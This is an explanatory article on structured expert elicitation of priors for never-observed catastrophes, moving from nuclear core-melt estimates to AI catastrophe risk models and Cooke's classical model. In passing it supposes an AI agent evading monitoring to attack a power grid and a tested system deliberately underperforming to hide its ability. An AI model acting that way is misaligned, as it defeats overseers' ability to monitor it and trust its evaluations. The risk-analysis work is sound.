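# Structured expert elicitation of priors for catastrophic technology failures that have never been observed

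## Why regulators ask experts for a probability that no failure record can supply

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for turning experts' knowledge of an unknown quantity into probability distributions. Regulators use it to judge dangers for which measurements are scarce or missing. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace the first attempt at a standard method to 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) documented how it had questioned its experts, opened the process to scientific review, and found that the experts differed widely. Core meltdown, the event that most worried nuclear regulators, had happened too rarely for them to estimate its probability from past cases. Anyone estimating the probability of a catastrophe caused by an AI system now faces the same shortage of data.

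On 26 February 1979, Norman Rasmussen, who had directed the NRC's Reactor Safety Study, told a congressional subcommittee that US reactors had run for a total of 310 years without a core melt (Easterling, 1980, *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*). Those 310 reactor-years are the exposure, the amount of operation during which the event could have happened. The unknown is the rate, the expected number of core melts per reactor-year.

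Suppose that core melts happen independently and at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is then e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% gives λ = 2.996/T, or roughly 3/T. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no melts would be below 5%, so statisticians call 3/T the 95% upper bound. For 310 reactor-years, the bound is just under 1 in 100 per year. An analyst who wants 99% confidence gets a higher bound of 1.5 in 100, the figure in Easterling's letter. Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends 3/n to surgeons who have done n operations (more than 30) without a particular disaster.

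The same formula shows how little the clean record has to say about lower rates.

| Supposed rate of core melts per reactor-year | Chance of none in 310 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% |

The right-hand column gives likelihoods, each the probability of the observed record if the rate had a given value. Someone who believed the rate was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and someone who believed it was 1 in 100,000 would both have expected no core melts in 310 reactor-years, so the record gave them almost no more reason to agree than before. Yet rates in this range were the ones that mattered, since the Reactor Safety Study's most likely value was 1.5 in 100,000. Lowering the 95% bound to that value through operating experience alone would take 200,000 reactor-years without a melt, or two thousand years with a hundred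 reactors. Regulators had to make decisions about plants long before then, and part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island melted the month after Rasmussen testified.

### Starting from a prior

The 95% bound comes from the likelihood alone, so it does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate lies below it. A probability for the rate also requires a prior, which is the probability distribution for a quantity before new data arrive. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. This gives the posterior, the distribution after the data are taken into account.

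If the prior probability of a disorder is small enough, the probability remains small even after a positive test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes how Smith's newborn daughter Casey became the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The prior was about one in 250,000, the proportion of newborns who have the disorder. The test catches 99.9% of affected babies and, by the paper's estimate, wrongly flags one healthy baby in 14,000. Among 250,000 newborns, one would have the disorder and almost certainly test positive, but so would about 18 healthy babies. The positive result therefore raised the probability that Casey was ill some 13,000-fold, but only to about one in 19, or 5.3%.

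The false-positive rate in that calculation was itself the rate of something nobody had yet seen. Using the 3/n bound for it would have put the probability that Casey was ill below 2%, while using the observed frequency of zero would have implied that she was certainly ill. The figure of 1 in 14,000 came from a prior based on what was known about the test and on talks with medical experts, which was then updated on the 13,000 clean results. The supposedly cautious bound would have been less cautious for Casey, since a high false-positive rate makes illness look less likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that when an analyst combines several such bounds, the pessimism compounds beyond the 5% level stated for each.

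When the record contains no events, an analyst cannot avoid consulting experts by choosing a prior that expresses no opinion, because there are several such priors and they disagree. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that was given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. Across a family of supposedly neutral priors, the 95% quantile of the risk after those 167 patients (the value that the risk has a 95% probability of falling below) ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. All of these priors also put half their probability on a risk above 50%, which no radiologist would have believed.

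They then tried a prior whose mean was the old agent's known risk, 15 in 10,000. It gave a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 75 in 10,000. Updating on the 167 patients lowered that 95% quantile to 11 in 10,000, about a sixteenth of the 3/n rule's figure.

That number also deserves some suspicion. If the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would be no reactions among 167 patients 78% of the time, so the data were only weak evidence that it was safer. Yet the mean estimate fell sevenfold, because the curve fitted to the two judgments gives roughly even odds that the risk is below two in a billion, an opinion nobody had expressed. An informative prior is better than a neutral one here, but the experts might not agree that a curve based on two numbers and a convenient formula represents their views.

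### Chance, and ignorance of the rate

Suppose everyone knew that the rate of core melts was exactly 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A hundred reactors running for thirty years would still have a 26% chance of at least one melt, and no amount of study would tell anyone whether one was coming. This uncertainty comes from chance. In practice nobody knows the rate either, and this second uncertainty comes from ignorance, which better evidence can reduce. An elicited prior for a rate describes that ignorance as a distribution over possible rates. Its probabilities are degrees of belief rather than long-run frequencies, since there is no long run of observations from which to calculate frequencies.

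A single stated probability combines the chance of a catastrophe with the expert's uncertainty about that chance, so it doesn't show how the expert should respond to new evidence. Suppose two regulators both put the chance of a catastrophe next year at 1 in 1,000. The first is sure of that figure. The second gives a 90% probability that the annual chance is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% probability that it is 91 in 10,000, which averages to 1 in 1,000. If a catastrophe then happens, the first regulator still says 1 in 1,000 for the following year. By Bayes' theorem, the second must now put 91% on the higher rate, which raises the estimate for the following year to about 8 in 1,000. To predict this difference, an observer would have needed to know how each regulator's beliefs were spread over the possible rates.

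Much about AI risk is unknown. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) attribute this to three causes. There is little historical data, and outside researchers have poor access to the systems. The third cause is that developers build these systems by fitting enormous numbers of internal values to data, instead of designing parts whose function an engineer could explain. The paper recommends structured elicitation with calibration (checking how well experts' stated probabilities match the facts) and risk models that analysts update as incidents and test results come in. It bases this largely on the practice of older industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have far more operating experience behind their models, so the recommendation needs testing before anyone relies on it for AI.

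### What an elicitation adds to a survey

Colson and Cooke distinguish between asking one expert for a best guess, informally surveying colleagues, and following a formal, documented procedure for obtaining and combining probabilities. They use "elicitation" only for the formal procedure.

In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) requires all the experts to agree on a definition of the quantity before anyone gives a number, since otherwise they may be answering different questions. The experts answer in numbers because "unlikely" can mean different things to different engineers. Typically each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. An expert who puts these at 1 in a million, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year is much less certain than a colleague who is confident of 1 in 50,000 to within a factor of two, even though both have the same central estimate.

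Experts need training before they can judge probabilities well. In the studies that O'Hagan reviews, ranges that people gave as 95% certain contained the true value as little as 65% of the time. He also ran small experiments on people attending his courses. He asked some for a taxi journey time that they were 95% sure would not be exceeded, and others for one that they were "almost sure" would not be exceeded. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. In another exercise, about the number of Muslims in England and Wales, people he first asked about a figure of 8 million then gave higher probabilities than people he first asked about 2 million. O'Hagan notes that the samples were not random, but the taxi result is a problem for assessing catastrophes, because extreme quantiles matter most there and people seem not to distinguish one extreme from another.

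Elicitation is harder when the probabilities are very small. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, published in 2024, draws on three pilot projects. One covered valve leaks with rates of around 1 in 100 million per hour or less, and most of the panel did not generally work with events that improbable. In another, on human error, some experts left the very unlikely cases blank, and one said of the numbers given, "I had no idea what they actually meant." After a training session on low probabilities, the panel's estimates became more consistent, but that does not show they became more accurate, and there was no untrained panel for comparison.

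Elicitation also differs from a survey in how the answers are handled. The experts give reasons, which are recorded so that a reader who doubts a number can see the evidence behind it. The NRC wants each contribution recorded under the expert's name, while O'Hagan lists who took part but not who said what. The organisers also decide in advance how to combine the answers, because an analyst who chose the method after seeing the distributions could, in effect, choose the result. The NRC asks the project team, the experts and the sponsor to agree on this procedure.

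There are two main ways to combine experts' judgements. In pooling, each expert answers separately and the analyst merges the distributions with a formula. This may be a plain average, or it may give some experts more weight, as in Cooke's classical model, which bases the weights on how experts score on questions with known answers. In the other approach, the experts meet, argue and try to agree on one distribution. SHELF, a package of templates and software, is widely used to run such meetings. Pooling protects a quiet expert from a domineering one, but it loses the debate in which experts might have corrected each other. Experts who meet may defer to one another or fall into groupthink, the drift towards whatever the whole group finds acceptable, which tends to leave the agreed distribution too narrow. O'Hagan, who helped to develop SHELF, concedes that nobody can say which leading protocol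 is most accurate. Testing them properly would take many real experts, randomly assigned to protocols, and questions whose answers later became known.

Elicitation does not create knowledge, and the NRC insists in its guidance that it is no substitute for data and that anyone who can collect data should do that instead. Colson and Cooke describe the ideal subject for elicitation as something measurable in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity to humans of a new substance, which may have been measured in other organisms. They also pass on a warning that where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour, there may be no predictive expertise to elicit. This is a serious difficulty for AI, since many routes to a catastrophe depend on what developers, users and attackers choose to do.

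A regulator who asks experts anyway will have a distribution over possible rates and, after some years, perhaps one or two incident reports with which to update it. With so little data, the prior will still largely determine the posterior. Analysts can even misidentify the prior. When Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) combined the reactor record with expert opinion in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, critics objected that they had confused which of the two was the prior. Regulators therefore need to know when an elicited prior for AI catastrophe is good enough to be worth updating on a handful of incident reports.

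## Defining the failure and breaking it into questions experts can answer

Before experts can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, the organisers have to define one. The definition must specify how much harm is needed, what part an AI system must have played, and the period and unit of exposure to which the probability applies. Regulators will later compare incident reports with the same definition, so it has to work for actual events as well as hypothetical ones.

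The harm threshold should be something an outsider could check, such as 1,000 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Organisers can also borrow from a published severity scale, such as the one in MIT's Delphi study of AI risks. A prior for catastrophe needs to give the probability of harm above the threshold. An average loss is a poor substitute, because an expected loss of $1 billion a year could mean losing that amount every year or a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $1 trillion. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack that give the expected damage in dollars per year. They acknowledge that their method handles rare, extreme losses badly, and that decision-makers may prefer the probability of harm above a stated amount.

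The causal condition is harder to write. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a definition of loss of control in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. It also argues that people can lose control of what they depend on, such as a reliable food supply, through disruption, without any AI system gaining control. Experts who held these two views would count different events as loss of control.

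Misuse raises another problem, because "caused by AI" can have two meanings. Suppose criminals would have carried out four attacks in a year without AI, and carry out six with it. The phrase could cover all six, if the criminals used AI in each, or only the extra two. Experts can estimate the difference between the two rates, which researchers call uplift, but investigators can't tell which two attacks were the extra ones. A regulator who wants to use incident reports to update these estimates therefore needs a condition that applies to a single incident, such as that the attack would have failed without a step an AI system carried out.

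The period needs a start date, an end date and a rule for deaths that occur after it ends. Experts also need to know which safeguards to assume. Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models assume every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI system, so their figures would be too high for a system whose safeguards worked.

### The unit of exposure

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe this year, when 20 advanced models are in service and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) work a total of 2 billion hours. Next year there will be 40 models and 20 billion agent-hours. The forecast for next year depends on whether the expert expects the risk per year, per model or per agent-hour to stay constant.

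| Rate assumed constant | Its value this year | Chance of a catastrophe next year |
|---|---|---|
| Per calendar year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Per model in service for a year | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Per million agent-hours | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100 |

The choice of unit depends on an assumption about what causes catastrophes. If the danger is a rare slip that any agent might make at any moment, agent-hours are a suitable unit. If the danger is a training flaw shared by every copy of a model, the number of models is a better unit, because a million hours worked by copies of one model are far from a million independent trials. A clean record counted in agent-hours would then look much more reassuring than it should, which gives interested parties a reason to argue over the unit.

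Converting between units can also introduce errors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the US aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, and equates it to one in 114,155 aircraft-years. That figure comes from dividing a billion by the 8,760 hours in a year, so it is right only for an aircraft that flies continuously. For one that flies 3,000 hours a year, the limit is about one in 333,000 aircraft-years.

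When experts estimate the chance that a cyberattack succeeds, it matters whether they mean a single attack or a whole campaign. A criminal may send 1,000 fraudulent emails in one campaign. If each email has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the campaign has a 63% chance of at least one success. Two experts who agree completely could therefore give answers that differ about 600-fold, if one is thinking of a single email and the other of the campaign.

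### Trying out the wording

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which unclear wording caused real problems. The study aimed to estimate how much a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) would help a criminal gang, already inside a large company's network, create working malware. Professional forecasters had put the gang's chance of success without an LLM at 25%, which gave the experts a common starting point.

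The experts then looked at five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a standard set of test tasks. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest of the five and 330 minutes to solve the hardest. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest the LLM could solve.

The workshop followed the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts study the material and answer alone, discuss each other's answers, and then answer again alone. The organisers combine the second set of answers. The discussion is meant to share evidence and expose different readings of the question, and the experts do not have to agree. In this study, they had 15 minutes per puzzle, including five for discussion.

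Eleven of the twenty invited experts accepted. Two could not attend, two left after the first hour, and seven answered everything. The organisers then excluded two experts' responses because conversations after the workshop confirmed that the two had misread the question. That left five people's answers on the harder puzzles, three from one discussion group and two from the other. On the fourth puzzle, the group of three gave final answers between 55% and 60%, while both members of the other group said 33%.

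Some of that gap was real disagreement. The first group thought an LLM able to solve such puzzles would greatly help a gang with limited skills. The second thought tidy puzzles had little to do with the messy work of making malware. But experts had also asked how well the company was defended, how long the gang had, and whether the LLM could solve the puzzle every time or just once. The organisers noticed that experts were making slightly different assumptions, and nobody can now tell how much of the gap those differences caused.

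Two misreadings among nine people is a lot for a one-sentence question. A misreading that produces a plausible number would probably go unnoticed, and the danger is greater with a catastrophe that has never happened, because there is no counterpart to the 25% baseline to make a strange answer stand out. By their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues had tightened the wording so that an LLM "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten.

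A dry run with a few people outside the panel could find such faults before they affect the panel's answers. The organisers can ask them to explain the question in their own words and to say which of several invented incidents would count, such as a blackout that killed 900 people, or a virus that an AI system designed and a person released. Another easy check is to plant errors and see whether reviewers notice them. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve estimates to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three, but this test had only one reviewer, in a field with many past cases for comparison.

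### One question or a chain of them

Organisers can ask for the probability of the catastrophe directly, or split the path to it into steps, ask for the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. A direct question is quick, but it makes it hard to learn why experts disagree. When 1,321 AI researchers answered one question about existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Organisers cannot tell from those answers alone whether the researchers disagreed about AI, about how people would respond to it, or about what the question meant.

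Analysts need a scenario to break the failure into questions. According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario specifies the initial hazard, the conditions it needs, the events that follow in causal order, the points where safeguards could hold or fail, and the final harm. Analysts can work backwards from the harm to its possible causes, which gives a fault tree, or forwards from the first event through the success or failure of each safeguard, which gives an event tree.

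Small steps are easier to judge and to match with test results, and they show where a safeguard would help most. However, Murray and colleagues point out that splitting a question can also make the answer worse. An expert judging whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything known about past break-ins, including methods nobody has listed. If the question is split by method, the estimate omits the unlisted ones. Experts may also imagine different methods at each step, so the combined estimate may not describe any one possible attack. Murray and colleagues therefore do not split a step when data show how often it succeeds but not how.

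Experts may find it difficult to agree on a chain of events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that people dispute the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios as well as the numbers in them. An expert who rejects the structure needs to be able to draw a different one, because the objection won't be visible from the numbers alone.

### How a product of four factors goes wrong

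Take a scenario in which an AI agent attacks a power grid and causes a blackout that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose the experts give these estimates:

- There is a 10% chance of an attempt in a given year.
- Monitoring misses 20% of attempts.
- The agent gets past the grid's other safeguards in 10% of attempts.
- The blackout would be bad enough to kill 1,000 people in 5% of cases.

Multiplying these four factors gives 1 in 10,000 per year. If every factor should have been twice as high, the true figure is sixteen times higher, or 1 in 625. If instead each factor could be too high or too low by up to three times, the error in the product depends on whether the mistakes are related. Independent mistakes partly cancel, leaving the product uncertain by a factor of roughly nine. If one mistaken belief pushes all four the same way, the product could be off by a factor of up to 81 in either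 direction, a range from 1 in 810,000 to 1 in 123.

The multiplication may also be wrong. Suppose one attempt in ten comes from a system much more capable than its tests suggested. Such a system would be better at evading monitoring, defeating the other safeguards and doing damage.

| Step | All attempts | Unusually capable system (10% of attempts) | Other systems (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring misses the attempt | 20% | 65% | 15% |
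| Agent gets past other safeguards | 10% | 55% | 5% |
| Blackout kills at least 1,000 | 5% | 32% | 2% |
| Product of the three | 0.1% | 11.4% | 0.015% |

The percentages for all attempts are the same as before, and each is correct as an average. But weighting the products in the two right-hand columns by 10% and 90% gives 1.16%, nearly twelve times the 0.1% in the first column. With the 10% chance of an attempt, the annual probability is about 1 in 860 instead of 1 in 10,000.

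The remedy is to ask about each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. An agent that monitoring has missed is more likely to be one of the capable ones, so its chance of getting past the other safeguards is 21% rather than 10%. If it gets past those too, the chance of 1,000 deaths is 27% rather than 5%. Murray and colleagues do this in their cyberattack models, though they ask experts to condition only on the step immediately before. This works if the experts take success at that step to mean that all the earlier ones succeeded too. In the grid example, an expert who forgot that monitoring had already failed would put the chance of 1,000 deaths at 18.5%, making the overall probability about a third too low.

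Dependence has the opposite effect on alternative routes to the same harm. If each of two routes has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% when they are independent, but only 10% when the same weakness opens both.

AI testing provides one example of a shared cause. Developers test a system to estimate what it can do, but it might perform below its ability, either because the testers did not draw out its full ability or because it underperformed deliberately. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would affect all their models at once and matter more than any other number in them. Repeated attempts are also related. Touzet and colleagues note that an attacker learns from failed attempts, so treating the attempts as independent understates the chance of an eventual breach.

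Multiplying factor scores together is still popular. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), for example, combines several factors this way into one loss-of-control score, which had a correlation of 0.57 with risk in simulated scenarios. The score may be good enough to rank systems, but it cannot serve as a prior because it is not a probability per unit of exposure.

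### What the cyberattack models required

The most detailed attempt to elicit a chain of factors for AI is nine models by Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step, and the steps come from a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics.

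Benchmark scores connect these factors to an AI system's abilities. For each factor, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty from either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. For each task, they estimated what the factor would be if that task were the hardest the AI system could solve. An analyst can then use a new system's score to look up the estimated risk without consulting the experts again. This only works while the benchmark still has unsolved tasks. One 2025 model solved about 20% of Cybench, and a successor released the same year solved about 60%. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, on which many attacks depend.

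The model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms had ten factors, so each expert made 50 estimates. For each one, the expert gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, a level of confidence that the true value lay within the range, and reasons. In the IDEA procedure, experts choose the confidence level because this seems to reduce overconfidence. After an online discussion, the experts went through the estimates again. The organisers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

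To combine the answers, the analysts repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. Using one expert at a time keeps each person's opinions together. If one expert puts two factors at 1% each and another puts both at 10%, averaging their products gives 0.5%, while multiplying their averages gives 0.3%.

Human experts worked on only this one model. For the other eight, the researchers used an LLM prompted with descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts. Where they could compare the two methods, the LLM's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is less than 3% of its proper value. The human and LLM estimates of the increase in total risk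 differed by more than tenfold in some cases.

Seven of the nine models showed a higher risk with the AI systems of autumn 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, because there are no data linking benchmark scores to real attacks. Their approach also depends on having a baseline. In their example, amateur hackers target a uranium-processing plant. If no such attack has ever happened, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any amount of help from AI still gives zero.

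### One group to imagine, another to estimate

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of catastrophes that have no baseline. One group would write detailed stories of disasters that have never happened, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how often each disaster would happen and what it would cost. The first group would add these figures to the estimates for disasters that have happened, publish the stories and the revised total, and start on the next story.

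The precedent cited for the proposal is an exercise that the US Treasury requires of insurers. In one version, a car bomb goes off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium across the city. Insurers must estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. They do not have to estimate how likely the bomb is, so the precedent supports the part of the proposal about estimating losses but not the part about estimating frequency, which is what a prior needs.

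Detail in a scenario helps experts estimate losses but makes frequency harder to estimate. The probability of a bomb attack at one exact street corner and time is negligible, so a frequency makes sense only for the wider class of attacks that the scenario represents. Carpenter and colleagues do not specify which details determine the class. The classes must not overlap, or adding up their frequencies will count some catastrophes twice.

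The main argument for using two groups is that people who have spent weeks on a frightening scenario may come to believe it, while underwriters who had no part in writing it can judge it calmly. Carpenter and colleagues admit that this fails if the scenario frightens the underwriters too. One exaggerated estimate could then push the total past the point where a regulator would ban a system, an error that an analyst who had never thought of the scenario would not have made.

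They also offer a mathematical case for writing the stories. A scenario with rate λ and average loss ξ adds λξ to the expected annual loss. An analyst with a probability π of thinking of the scenario without the story would miss (1 − π)λξ on average. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year, a loss of $100 billion and a 30% chance of thinking of it, the analyst misses an average of $70 million a year. But this calculation takes the underwriters' figures as the standard of comparison, so it proves only the obvious point that leaving scenarios out makes the total smaller. It does not prove that including them brings the total closer to the truth. The model allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that they average out to zero.

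The proposal has other weaknesses, several of which Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. Their model treats catastrophes as independent, although one successful attack may inspire others. Publishing the stories could teach attackers, and an AI system with harmful aims might choose actions that nobody had described. Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the method and say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it.

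### Scenarios nobody thought of

Experts will miss some scenarios, however many they consider. Risk analysts usually cover these with a "leak" term, the probability that the harm happens without any of the listed causes. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, and argue that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. Carpenter and colleagues leave unimagined catastrophes out of their estimate, and warn that analysts who have imagined many catastrophes may become overconfident about the ones they haven't.

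Zero is a bad prior probability for catastrophe by an unlisted route, because Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of zero. If a catastrophe then happened by such a route, Bayesian updating could not correct the model.

Organisers can instead ask the experts to estimate the missing term. For example, they can ask the experts to suppose that a catastrophe meeting the definition has happened, and to say how likely it is to have followed one of the listed routes. If an expert says 60%, and the listed routes add up to 1 in 10,000 per year, the total is 1 in 6,000 per year, and "everything else" accounts for 1 in 15,000. Before answering, the experts could look at disasters in other industries and count how many followed a route that earlier safety studies had described.

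The organisers can also ask each expert for the total before showing them the list, then subtract the expert's estimates for the listed routes. If the total is smaller than the sum of those estimates, the expert's answers are inconsistent and the expert needs to reconsider one of them.

Either way, the experts should give a range. If the expert who said 60% thinks the listed routes' share could be as low as 20% or as high as 90%, the total lies between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 9,000 per year, even if every listed probability is right. Reporting "everything else" on its own line lets a regulator see how much of the prior depends on it.

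## Scoring and weighting experts with seed questions: Cooke's classical model

Experts who understand a question in the same way can still give very different answers, and a regulator who wants a single prior has to combine them. Cooke's classical model pools their answers, weighting each expert by performance on seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have true answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, published the method in 1991. Its name refers to classical hypothesis testing, because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests it against the true answers. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) lists 45 panels that had used the method, on subjects from volcanoes to option trading.

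### From three quantiles to a distribution

Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every seed and target question. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl give these answers to a target question about the rate of AI catastrophe per model-year (one model in service for one year).

| Expert | 5% quantile | 50% quantile | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Ben | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
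| Carl | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The analyst first sets the intrinsic range, the interval that must contain every expert's distribution. It runs from the lowest quantile any expert gave to the highest, widened if necessary to include the true answer to a seed question. The analyst then extends it at each end by an "overshoot", usually 10% of its length. Here the experts' answers span five orders of magnitude, so the analyst measures length on a logarithmic scale, and the range becomes roughly 1 in 32 million to 1 in 32.

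An expert's three quantiles divide this range into four intervals, which hold 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the expert's probability. The analyst spreads each portion evenly across its interval, because this assumes as little as possible beyond what the expert said. Ann puts 45% between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, so half of that, 22.5%, lies above 1 in 1,000. Adding the 5% in her top interval gives a 27.5% probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 1,000.

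### Statistical accuracy

Suppose the three have also answered ten seed questions. For each expert, the analyst counts how many of the true answers fell in each of the four intervals and divides by the number of seeds, M, to get the shares s. If an expert's quantiles are right, these shares should come close to p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) in the long run. The analyst measures how far they are from p with a quantity known as relative information:

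I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

I(s, p) is zero when the shares match p exactly, and an interval with no true answers in it adds nothing to the sum. If an expert's quantiles are right and the seeds are independent of each other, 2M·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Statistical accuracy is the p-value, the probability that an expert with correct quantiles would get a value at least this large by chance.

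The true answer fell below Carl's 5% quantile on three questions and above his 95% quantile on three others, so his value is 20 × (0.6 ln 6 + 0.4 ln 0.444) = 15.01.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | 2M·I(s, p) | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| Carl | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.0018 |

These three patterns come from *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021), which reports Carl's score as around 0.01, though the formula gives about a fifth of that. Carl's 90% ranges missed the true value on six of the ten seeds, which would almost never happen to a well-calibrated expert. Ann's score of 0.83 means only that her results are unremarkable for a well-calibrated expert, not that her probabilities are 83% likely to be right. It is the highest score possible with ten seeds.

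### The information score

An expert could avoid surprises by giving enormous ranges for everything. The second score favours experts whose distributions are concentrated. For each question, the analyst works out what share rₖ of the intrinsic range each of the expert's intervals takes up, and computes

information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

The result is zero for an expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range. The analyst then averages the results over the seed questions.

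The information score measures how concentrated an expert's probability is, which is not quite the same as how narrow the interval is. In an example from Hanea and Nane, with a range of 0 to 100%, quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. Among 322 experts in studies from before 2006, information scores ran from 0.25 to 3.81, with a median of 1.47. Scores are hard to compare between panels because one expert with an extreme answer lengthens the range and raises everyone else's score.

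### From scores to a pooled distribution

The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores, sets the result to zero for anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff, and divides each result by the total so that the weights add up to one. Suppose the information scores are 1.0 for Ann, 1.5 for Ben and 2.5 for Carl, who scores highest because his ranges are narrow.

| Expert | Statistical accuracy × information | Weight with no cutoff | Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 |
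|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.828 | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Ben | 0.592 | 41.5% | 41.7% |
| Carl | 0.0045 | 0.3% | 0 |

Carl loses almost all his influence even without the cutoff. To match Ann's weight, he would need an information score of about 460. Statistical accuracy scores can vary by many factors of ten, while information scores vary much less, so information mainly affects the relative weights of experts who are about equally accurate.

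The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. For example, the pooled probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 is 58.3% of Ann's 27.5% plus 41.7% of Ben's 50%, or 37%.

| Pool | Median rate | Probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance weights | 1 in 3,800 | 37% | 1 in 440 |
| Equal weights | 1 in 33,000 | 27% | 1 in 610 |

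Changing the weights moves the median almost ninefold but the mean by less than half. A regulator who wants the chance of a catastrophe in the next model-year needs the mean, which depends heavily on the highest rates. With performance weights, 41% of the mean comes from rates above 1 in 100. Ann and Ben said only that there was a 5% chance of a rate that high, and the overshoot determined how far above 1 in 100 it could be. If the analyst had chosen an overshoot of 20% instead of 10%, the mean would have been 1 in 300. Anyone assessing a prior made this way should ask to see it with several overshoots.

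### Why there is a cutoff, and how to set it

Cooke and Goossens rejected choosing whatever weights make the pool score best on the seeds, because an expert's influence would then bear little relation to that expert's performance. They also wanted a "strictly proper" scoring rule, under which experts can expect the greatest weight only by stating their real beliefs. The rule needs the cutoff to have this property. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, Cooke (2016) proves that the rule is strictly proper for independent seeds as their number grows without limit. With ten seeds this holds only approximately, and the rule does not stop an expert from shading the answers to target questions.

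The theory requires a cutoff but doesn't specify its value, so many analysts optimise it. They try each expert's statistical accuracy in turn as the cutoff, score the resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the pool with the highest product of the two scores. In the example, the candidate pools are everyone, Ann and Ben, and Ann alone.

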